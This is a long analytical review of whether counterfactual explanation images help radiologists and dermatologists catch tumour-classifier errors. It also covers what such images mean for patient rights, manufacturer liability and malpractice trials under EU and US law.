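Asking people to predict a classifier's decisions gives counterfactuals an unfair advantage over heatmaps if people see the explanations while they predict. A GANterfactual image always moves towards the other class, so if the lungs in the altered X-ray are cloudier than in the original, the classifier must have called the original healthy. Anyone who notices this can name the decision without knowing what the classifier uses to make it. A heatmap doesn't reveal the decision this way, because it may colour the lungs whichever way the decision went.

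Researchers can avoid this by having people study explained examples and then make predictions on new, unexplained X-rays, or by showing the whole range for every image. Singla and colleagues took the second approach, with videos that always ran from a healthy heart to an enlarged one. Kuhl and colleagues' alien-feeding game came close to the first, since players had to apply what they had learned to new choices.

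The hint neither harms nor helps the radiologist, because she already knows that the classifier labelled the mass "benign". She needs to predict what the label would have been if the mass had looked worse. Even perfect predictions aren't enough to catch an error. A layperson might learn to predict every "pneumonia" label without knowing which of those patients have pneumonia. Prediction becomes useful when the person also knows medicine. A dermatologist who can predict that a ruler will raise the score will distrust a high score for a photograph with a ruler in it.

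### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) is the most direct test of whether counterfactual images help readers recognise a classifier's mistakes. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 X-rays in which a classifier had predicted one of six findings. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three heatmaps side by side and once with a counterfactual video, made with the latent-shift method of Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, and a heatmap of what the video changed. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. With a perfect explanation, they would rate every correct prediction 5 and every false positive 1.

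With counterfactuals, confidence in correct reports rose by 0.15 (p = 0.01). Confidence in false reports, which should have fallen, did not change significantly (+0.04, p = 0.57). The researchers acknowledge that detecting false positives remained difficult.

The gap between the two matters most, since a radiologist whose confidence rises for every report has learned nothing about which ones to believe. The gap widened by 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. With 240 ratings of each kind and a standard deviation of about 1, the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so chance alone could easily produce a difference this large.

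The results for masses look better, and they matter most here because a mass on a chest X-ray may be a lung tumour. Confidence rose by 0.25 for real masses and fell by 0.15 for false ones, so the gap widened by 0.40. But there were only 40 ratings of each kind, and if they varied as much as the other ratings, the standard error is about 0.22. Masses also had the best result of the six findings, and the best of six will often look good by luck. The result justifies a larger study on masses but is too uncertain to rely on.

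A counterfactual might have helped, for example, when the classifier mistook a port for a mass, as it sometimes did. (A port is a small device that surgeons implant under the skin, often to give chemotherapy.) In the video, the port shrank as the score fell, which made it obvious that the classifier had not found a mass. One radiologist also came to believe that the classifier was detecting pneumothorax from the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition.

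A heatmap with a bright patch on the port might have given the same warning, though. Every condition in the study included an explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than the prediction alone. It also covers only false positives, whereas the radiologist with the disputed mammogram suspects a false negative.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe another experiment, by Naiseh and others, in which 41 medical practitioners judged software recommendations about chemotherapy, based on tables of patient data. The practitioners found counterfactuals and examples of similar patients easier to understand than the other explanations. They were also more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. The results with the invented mammograms were much the same. In earlier interviews, the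 same team had found that some clinicians skipped the explanations, while others looked to them to confirm what they already thought.

### Tumours with other kinds of explanation

There is better evidence for tumours, but it concerns heatmaps, outlined regions and written reasons rather than counterfactuals. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of melanoma with specialist readers here. Its classifier detects features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and reports melanoma if it finds at least two. It also lists these features and outlines where it found them. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles first alone, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation.

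The classifier's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Meanwhile, the clinicians' trust in the classifier's decisions rose by 17.5%, and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%.

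Those percentages make the changes look larger than they were. The average trust score rose from about 6.7 to about 6.95, or roughly 3.5%. The 17.5% is presumably the average of the percentage changes for individual images. That method exaggerates increases because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

Clinicians also trusted the classifier about equally whether it was confident or uncertain. In the last phase, they could see how confident it was about each mole, and their average trust score was 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. Their trust did depend on whether the classifier agreed with them, averaging 7.55 for diagnoses that matched their own and 4.8 for those that didn't.

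When the classifier was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without the explanation and 67.9% of the time with it. The increase isn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The study therefore doesn't establish that explanations increased over-reliance, but it also provides no evidence that they reduced it.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a clear benefit from explanations in another experiment, in which radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Those with unexplained AI support reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, and those with explained support reached 83.8%, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The disease detection rate was 90.4% in both groups. If that rate is the share of diseased X-rays they caught, the whole gain came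 from fewer false alarms, and the share of healthy X-rays they cleared must have risen from about 68% to 77%. That would be useful, but it would not help with missed tumours.

By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* provides only weak evidence that heatmaps help radiologists. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster, but people are usually faster and more accurate the second time they see an image.

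Willingness to use a tool is an even less direct measure of reliance. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried simulated tools for staging tumours (judging how far a cancer has spread). They said they were more likely to adopt the versions with explanations than one without. Many also felt the deeper explanations were not worth the effort.

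### Expertise and timing

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest figures on right and wrong advice. In its first experiment, 623 laypeople each judged 12 photographs as melanoma or harmless mole, before and after seeing the AI's answer. The AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. Each person received one of four versions: the bare answer with a confidence figure, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a vision-language model. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

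| Version | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The order is the same in both columns. None of the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though only written explanations caused a statistically significant increase in harm over the answer alone.

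On average the written explanations still helped, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the bare answer, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. The gain and loss would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time, and below that people would do better without the explanation. A hospital could calculate this break-even rate for its own classifier, but an average gain does not help a patient whose melanoma the AI has called harmless.

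None of the versions included counterfactual images. The similar images come closest, but they support the AI's answer, whereas a counterfactual shows what would change it. People might respond differently to counterfactuals, perhaps more sceptically.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. One of the four main diseases was a cancer, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The answer without an explanation helped most, raising the share of correct first choices by about 26 percentage points. The written explanation helped least, raising it by about 18, although that difference may be due to chance. Wrong answers hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects against bad advice.

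That conclusion needs some caution because the physicians got only 11.5% of their first choices right without the AI, so a wrong answer from the AI could lower their accuracy very little. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score stays at zero. Better evidence comes from comparing the physicians with 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more on the same task. Written explanations also helped the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy better than they did without AI.

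Xu and colleagues also had people decide before seeing the AI's answer in half of the conditions, and showed the answer first in the other half. Final accuracy was about the same. But among physicians with written explanations, the share who were right only on cases where the AI was also right was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. This measure is crude, since each person saw only two or three wrong answers. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* appears to describe the same work after its publication in Nature Medicine in August 2026. It reports the suggestion that software should make users commit to a first opinion before it shows them anything. The MASAI screening trial handled its marks in a similar way.

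The form of an explanation can matter as much as its content. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment in which radiologists used a language model. The radiologists did best and relied on the model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it presented a differential diagnosis, a list of candidate diseases like those doctors write themselves. The list's familiarity may have made it more convincing than it deserved to be. A counterfactual mammogram looks even more familiar to a radiologist, so it could have the same effect.

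### The cost of ignoring good advice

Concern about over-reliance can obscure under-reliance, where readers ignore correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. In separate sessions, each participant read every scan without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. Ignoring correct advice harmed their performance more than following incorrect advice. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

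*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives more figures from what is evidently the published version of this trial, in The Lancet Digital Health. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For a reader who gets 80% right unaided, that would mean getting about 88% right. But this compares correct advice with no advice, so it doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the answer, and it leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

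The AI's accuracy also partly explains why under-reliance did more harm. Its advice was correct on 80% of the scans, so each reader had 40 chances to ignore good advice and only ten to follow bad advice. Even if readers made both mistakes at the same rate, under-reliance would cause four times as many wrong diagnoses. With a less accurate AI, following bad advice would account for a larger share of the errors.

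Other work has found similar results, however. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart traces and other examinations and gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and the professionals ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

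These findings are the best argument for explanations that only make a classifier more persuasive. If doctors often dismiss correct advice, a convincing picture could save patients even if it doesn't help doctors tell when the classifier is wrong. The argument depends on the classifier being clearly better than the doctor on the cases where they disagree, which a hospital would have to check. Because this is an argument for persuasion rather than explanation, a hospital could also try other ways of persuading its doctors, such as showing them how often the classifier had been right when they overruled it.

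### Where the evidence overlaps, and where it doesn't

Very little of this research is about counterfactuals and tumours at once. The table sorts the main studies.

| | Tumours or possible tumours | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (masses, one of six findings) | Singla and colleagues (enlarged heart); Mertes and colleagues (pneumonia) |
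| Counterfactuals from tables of data | Naiseh's chemotherapy study | Brown and colleagues (deterioration in hospital) |
| Other explanations | Chanda and colleagues (melanoma); Xu and colleagues (melanoma, and one lymphoma); *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (lung lesions) | Gaube and colleagues (bleeding in the skull); the eye-tracking study (prescriptions) |

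The top left cell contains 40 X-rays and two radiologists. Other kinds of AI assistance also lack evidence from realistic settings. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), which concerns prostate cancer on MRI, notes that very few studies examine AI assistance with specialists making real clinical decisions.

How far the other results apply here depends on why explanations so often fail to expose errors. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* summarises experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that suggest why. People relied less on wrong AI advice when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task themselves, or when they earned money for being right. When the task was difficult and the explanation equally complicated, the explanation didn't help.

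The port is an easy case by this standard. Deciding whether a faint shadow is a mass takes years of training, but anyone who has seen a port will notice one shrinking. A counterfactual should help readers notice errors where the classifier has used something that plainly isn't disease.

The disputed mammogram is a harder case. If the altered version has a more ragged margin and the classifier now labels it "malignant", the radiologist learns that the classifier uses the margin, as she would want. But a classifier can use the right feature and still misjudge it, and the counterfactual would look much the same whether the original "benign" was right or wrong. To decide, she has to judge how ragged the real margin is, which is the task she started with. A sensible-looking change may wrongly reassure her and lead her to drop a correct suspicion.

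A counterfactual that exposes a classifier's bad reason for a decision can also mislead a radiologist, because the decision may still be correct. If the score depends on a surgical clip and the patient does have cancer, a radiologist who dismisses the score because of the clip rejects a correct answer. This does no harm if she relies on her own reading instead and that reading is good, but the explanation does harm if she takes the bad reason as evidence that there is no cancer.

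A trial could settle much of this by comparing how radiologists read tumour images with known biopsy results when shown the bare score, a heatmap or a counterfactual. They would commit to a diagnosis before seeing any of these. Such a trial would be difficult because it needs many wrong predictions. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%, it would need about 385 readings of wrong predictions in each group, and more if readings by the same person resemble one another. With 20 radiologists per group and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, each radiologist would have to read nearly 100 images.

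## What a counterfactual can and cannot do for accountability

A counterfactual image may matter to someone later even if it doesn't help the radiologist catch an error. Suppose she accepts the "benign" label and the mass turns out to be cancer. The patient will want to know how that happened, and so may her lawyer, the hospital and the manufacturer. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people in the patient's position understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better one, though their main example was a refused loan.

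### The three purposes, tried on a tumour

A counterfactual's advice on what to change mostly fails here, because a patient can't act on it as a loan applicant can. Smartphone apps are a small exception, since a user might learn that bad lighting or a ruler had raised the score, and take a better photograph. But the user needs an accurate label, and retaking the photograph until the app returns "benign" only teaches him how to get that result.

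A counterfactual can help someone contest a decision in some cases. A lender may hold thousands of records about an applicant, and a counterfactual shows which of them mattered. If the lender has the applicant's income wrong, the applicant can object. A mammogram has no such entries to correct, so the counterfactual has to expose some other error. The patient has a good reason to object if the label changes when a surgical clip disappears and the mass stays the same. A label that changes when the margin of the mass becomes more ragged gives her no such reason, though it may still be wrong.

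How much an explanation helps also depends on who decides next. Wachter and colleagues describe four ways to handle a challenge: a person decides afresh and ignores the software, a person decides with the software's result and the objection in view, a person checks the input and lets the software decide again, or the software decides again with nobody involved. They point out that when a person starts afresh, the reasons for the old decision make no practical difference to the new one. Most challenges to a tumour reading would go this way. The patient asks for a second opinion, and another radiologist studies the mammogram or orders an ultrasound, regardless of what the classifier based its result on.

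Counterfactuals are best at helping patients understand a decision, as long as the patient knows what the image explains. Wachter and colleagues took their definition from the philosophy of knowledge: "If q were false, S would not believe p." Here S is the classifier, p is "this mammogram is benign" and q might be "the margin of the mass is smooth". They stress that the belief need not be true, and that q need not have anything to do with p. In their example, someone believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but is not evidence that it is true.

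A counterfactual image can help explain why the classifier gave the mammogram its label. It doesn't show whether the patient has cancer, which a biopsy or follow-up over the next year or two can settle. A negligence lawsuit also depends on whether the doctor acted reasonably given what she knew at the time, and neither a biopsy nor a counterfactual made afterwards can show that.

### What European data protection law gives the patient

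Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person who faces such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

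Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since recognised such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the Court held that Article 15 gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is effectively a counterfactual, but the ruling leaves national courts free to ask for something else.

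The Court also requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the facts of the case show why. The credit agency had sent the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good, but the assessment the operator received had led to the refusal. For a tumour classifier, this amounts to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful to how the classifier reached its decision. A counterfactual mammogram that reflected the generator's tendencies instead would not meet this requirement, even if it looked realistic.

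Checking an explanation is harder than demanding one. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the agency should hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could verify her own score. The Court of Justice didn't require this. A company that cites trade secrets or other people's privacy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. With a commercial tumour classifier, an expert might test the software in private, and the patient might get a few sentences and perhaps a picture.

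But a tumour reading that a doctor has signed usually isn't a decision based solely on automated processing, so these rights may never arise. If a radiologist signed whatever the classifier returned, a patient could argue that the score was itself the decision, by analogy with the Court's 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, that ruling treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract. Wachter and colleagues also cite official guidance that nobody should use fabricated human involvement as a loophole. However, SCHUFA was about contracts, and it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends to a diagnosis.

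The patient with the disputed mammogram therefore has the weakest claim to an explanation, even though hers would be the most interesting, because a radiologist who disagrees with the classifier's output has plainly made her own decision. The claim would be strongest in a screening programme where the classifier cleared low-risk mammograms and no radiologist looked at them. Such a programme would also have to comply with Article 22(4), which allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and requires safeguards in either case. When a radiologist does read the mammogram, the patient can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include any score in her file.

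### Rules for manufacturers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who make and use the software. Article 13 requires manufacturers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand those limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule it. A counterfactual image might help a manufacturer comply, but neither article requires one, or any other explanation of individual results.

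Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Tumour classifiers normally count as high-risk for a different reason, because they are medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Annex III includes software for emergency triage, but not for the ordinary reading of a mammogram or slide. A patient whose cancer a classifier missed therefore has a less clear right to an explanation under the Act than someone refused a loan.

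The duties in Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to medical devices yet either. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, the original date for devices was 2 August 2027, so manufacturers have gained a year. (The EU's separate rules on medical devices already apply.)

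The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that analyses medical images as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, partly on condition that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but this exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A good explanation may therefore help exempt a program that works on lab results from FDA oversight, but it can't exempt a tumour classifier. A program that redraws a patient's mammogram as a counterfactual also processes a medical image, so the FDA would probably regard it as a device function too, and the manufacturer would have to show that it works.

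In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding transparency principles, which recommend that manufacturers tell users about a device's intended use, its performance and limitations, and the logic behind its results when that is available. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid imposing monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

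### Who answers for a missed tumour

Lawsuits in radiology are typically about missed tumours. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the UK and Ireland, cites a British review of medical claims over 11 years. Almost a third of the claims named radiology as the main specialty at fault, mostly for an alleged missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour. The doctor who signs the report is the obvious person to sue. The hospital may be liable for its staff, and for choosing the software or making doctors use it. The manufacturer may be liable for the product.

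In practice, manufacturers have often escaped liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer wasn't liable because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. Manufacturers can easily add such a clause. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm from products that they require doctors to use. Developers, it says, should carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data.

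The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors accused of malpractice, has made a similar complaint about current UK law. In June 2026, the news site Arab48 reported the society's warning that doctors can be held fully liable for an error that came from the software, such as an AI system's failure to detect a lung tumour on a scan. The society wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act of 1987, so that developers and manufacturers would share the liability.

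The EU has already taken that step with its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old directive of 1985 still governs classifiers placed on the market before then. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. With a network of 25 million weights, proving the defect and the causal link would usually be hopeless, so the directive helps her in two ways.

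Under Article 9, a claimant who has made her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. From August 2028, the AI Act's requirements could be among those safety rules. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case because the technology is complex, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

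A counterfactual image could help the patient at this point. A missed tumour isn't a defect in itself, because every classifier misses some and the directive's test is the safety that people are entitled to expect. But if her expert removes the surgical clip from the mammogram without altering the mass, and the label changes from "benign" to "malignant", the expert has shown that the classifier would have flagged this cancer but for the clip. This is much closer to what a court needs than an accuracy figure. The patient must still show that the radiologist would have recalled her if the classifier had flagged the mammogram, and that earlier treatment would have helped. The manufacturer can also reply that one clip in one image is bad luck, not a defect. Wachter and colleagues themselves say that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess an algorithm for bias,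 so the patient would do well to have an audit by outside experts too.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with the software

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor was negligent, and it may judge a doctor harshly for dismissing a correct warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality that led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned the jurors to five versions of the cases, which varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

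In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. So the patient's support rose by about 17 points when the AI had contradicted the radiologist, but fell by only about six when it had agreed with her. In the other case, a lung cancer on a CT scan, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

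Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong. In cancer screening, the share of warnings that are wrong can be very high. In the MASAI trial, about 100 of every 1,000 mammograms got the top risk score, and ordinary screening finds cancer in roughly five women per 1,000. Even if all five were among the 100, 95% of the top scores would belong to women without a detected cancer. A juror who knows this may judge a radiologist who dismissed a top score more leniently.

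These experiments measure opinions about a short written story, without lawyers, witnesses or a discussion among jurors. Bettelheim notes that few precedents exist for how AI might change liability in radiology. A follow-up by the same team found that double-checking the AI's results could make the doctor look less liable. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that the study didn't explore the reasons.

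Other countries leave the judgement largely to experts. German courts, for example, rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint. For this reason, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared American and German adults with German physicians. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice and gave her either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

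| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.) For a given dose, every group rated the doctor higher if the AI had recommended that dose. Among American adults the difference was 0.42 points for either dose. The difference was also statistically significant for German physicians judging the non-standard dose and for German adults judging the standard one, but not in the other two German comparisons. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from following AI, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had argued in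 *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* from an earlier experiment with 2,000 Americans. All the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole found even the lowest-rated choice fairly reasonable. The case also involved choosing a treatment, not reading an image.

None of these experiments gave participants an explanation of the AI's output, so the results can't show whether a counterfactual would have protected the doctor. It plausibly could, if she had dismissed a warning because the image showed that the warning depended on a clip, and had written that down. It could also hurt the radiologist with the disputed mammogram, who noticed the mass, unlike the radiologists in the invented lawsuits. If a counterfactual led her to accept the "benign" label, a jury would learn that she had suspected cancer but changed her mind because of a computer-generated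 image.

### What to keep in the record

Anything that is to protect the doctor or help the patient has to survive until the lawsuit, perhaps years later. Classifiers change in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual must come from the model as it stood when it made the decision. Either the software computes one at the time, or somebody archives a copy of the model or keeps logs of its state. For a tumour classifier, a useful record would contain:

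- the image exactly as the classifier received it, with the score, the threshold and the software version;
- the generator's version and settings, including the distance measure and the random starting point, and the number of searches it ran;
- every counterfactual image that the radiologist saw, with the score that the classifier gave the finished picture;
- her own reading before she saw any of this, and what she wrote afterwards.

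A counterfactual image's value for accountability depends mostly on when it was made. If the radiologist had it on her screen, it is evidence of what she knew, even if it was unfaithful to the classifier, because she may reasonably have relied on it. If an expert makes it three years later, it is evidence only about the classifier. Archiving a copy of the classifier is more useful still, because both sides can then run their own tests. A hospital could store counterfactuals only for mammograms on which the radiologist and the classifier disagree.

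The record also creates a risk, because the counterfactual for a "benign" label is a realistic picture of this patient's breast with a cancer she may not have. If it ends up unmarked among her real images, another doctor could act on it. Lapid (2026), in *Fake medical images pose 'high-stakes' risk, study finds*, reports an experiment in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. When the radiologists didn't know the study's purpose, only 41% of them spontaneously identified the generated images. Once they knew that some X-rays were synthetic, they told real from synthetic with 75% accuracy. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, warned of fraudulent lawsuits over fabricated fractures. The researchers suggest invisible watermarks, and a hospital could also store counterfactuals in a separate archive.

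### How the image could mislead a court

An honest counterfactual can mislead a court too, particularly if one side made it for the trial. Another equally valid image may exist, and the expert can choose which one to show. Suppose that a search from a random starting point changes the clip in one run out of ten and the margin of the mass in the other nine. An expert who wants to blame the clip and runs 20 searches has a chance of

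1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

of getting at least one image that serves the purpose. That image really does change the label, and the classifier really does respond to the clip. The misleading part is the 19 or so images that the court never sees.

The other danger is hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. A counterfactual image may make this bias worse than an arrow on the film would. The patient's lawyer can put the original mammogram beside a version with a more ragged margin, which the classifier labels "malignant", and jurors who look back at the original will then know exactly where to look. The defence can use the same pair to argue that the abnormality was easy to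 miss, because the real mass looks almost smooth beside the altered one. The pair shows what change would lead the classifier to label the mass malignant, not what a careful radiologist should have noticed.

Counterfactuals have an advantage over most expert opinion because the other side can check them. Anybody with the archived classifier can run it on both images and see whether the label changes. To keep either side from choosing only the images that help its case, the two could agree on the generator, the distance measure and the number of searches beforehand and show the court every result. In a system like Germany's, the court's own expert could run the searches. If 18 of 20 images changed the margin and two changed the clip, the judge would know that the clip was not the only explanation, although the ratio would depend partly on the generator.
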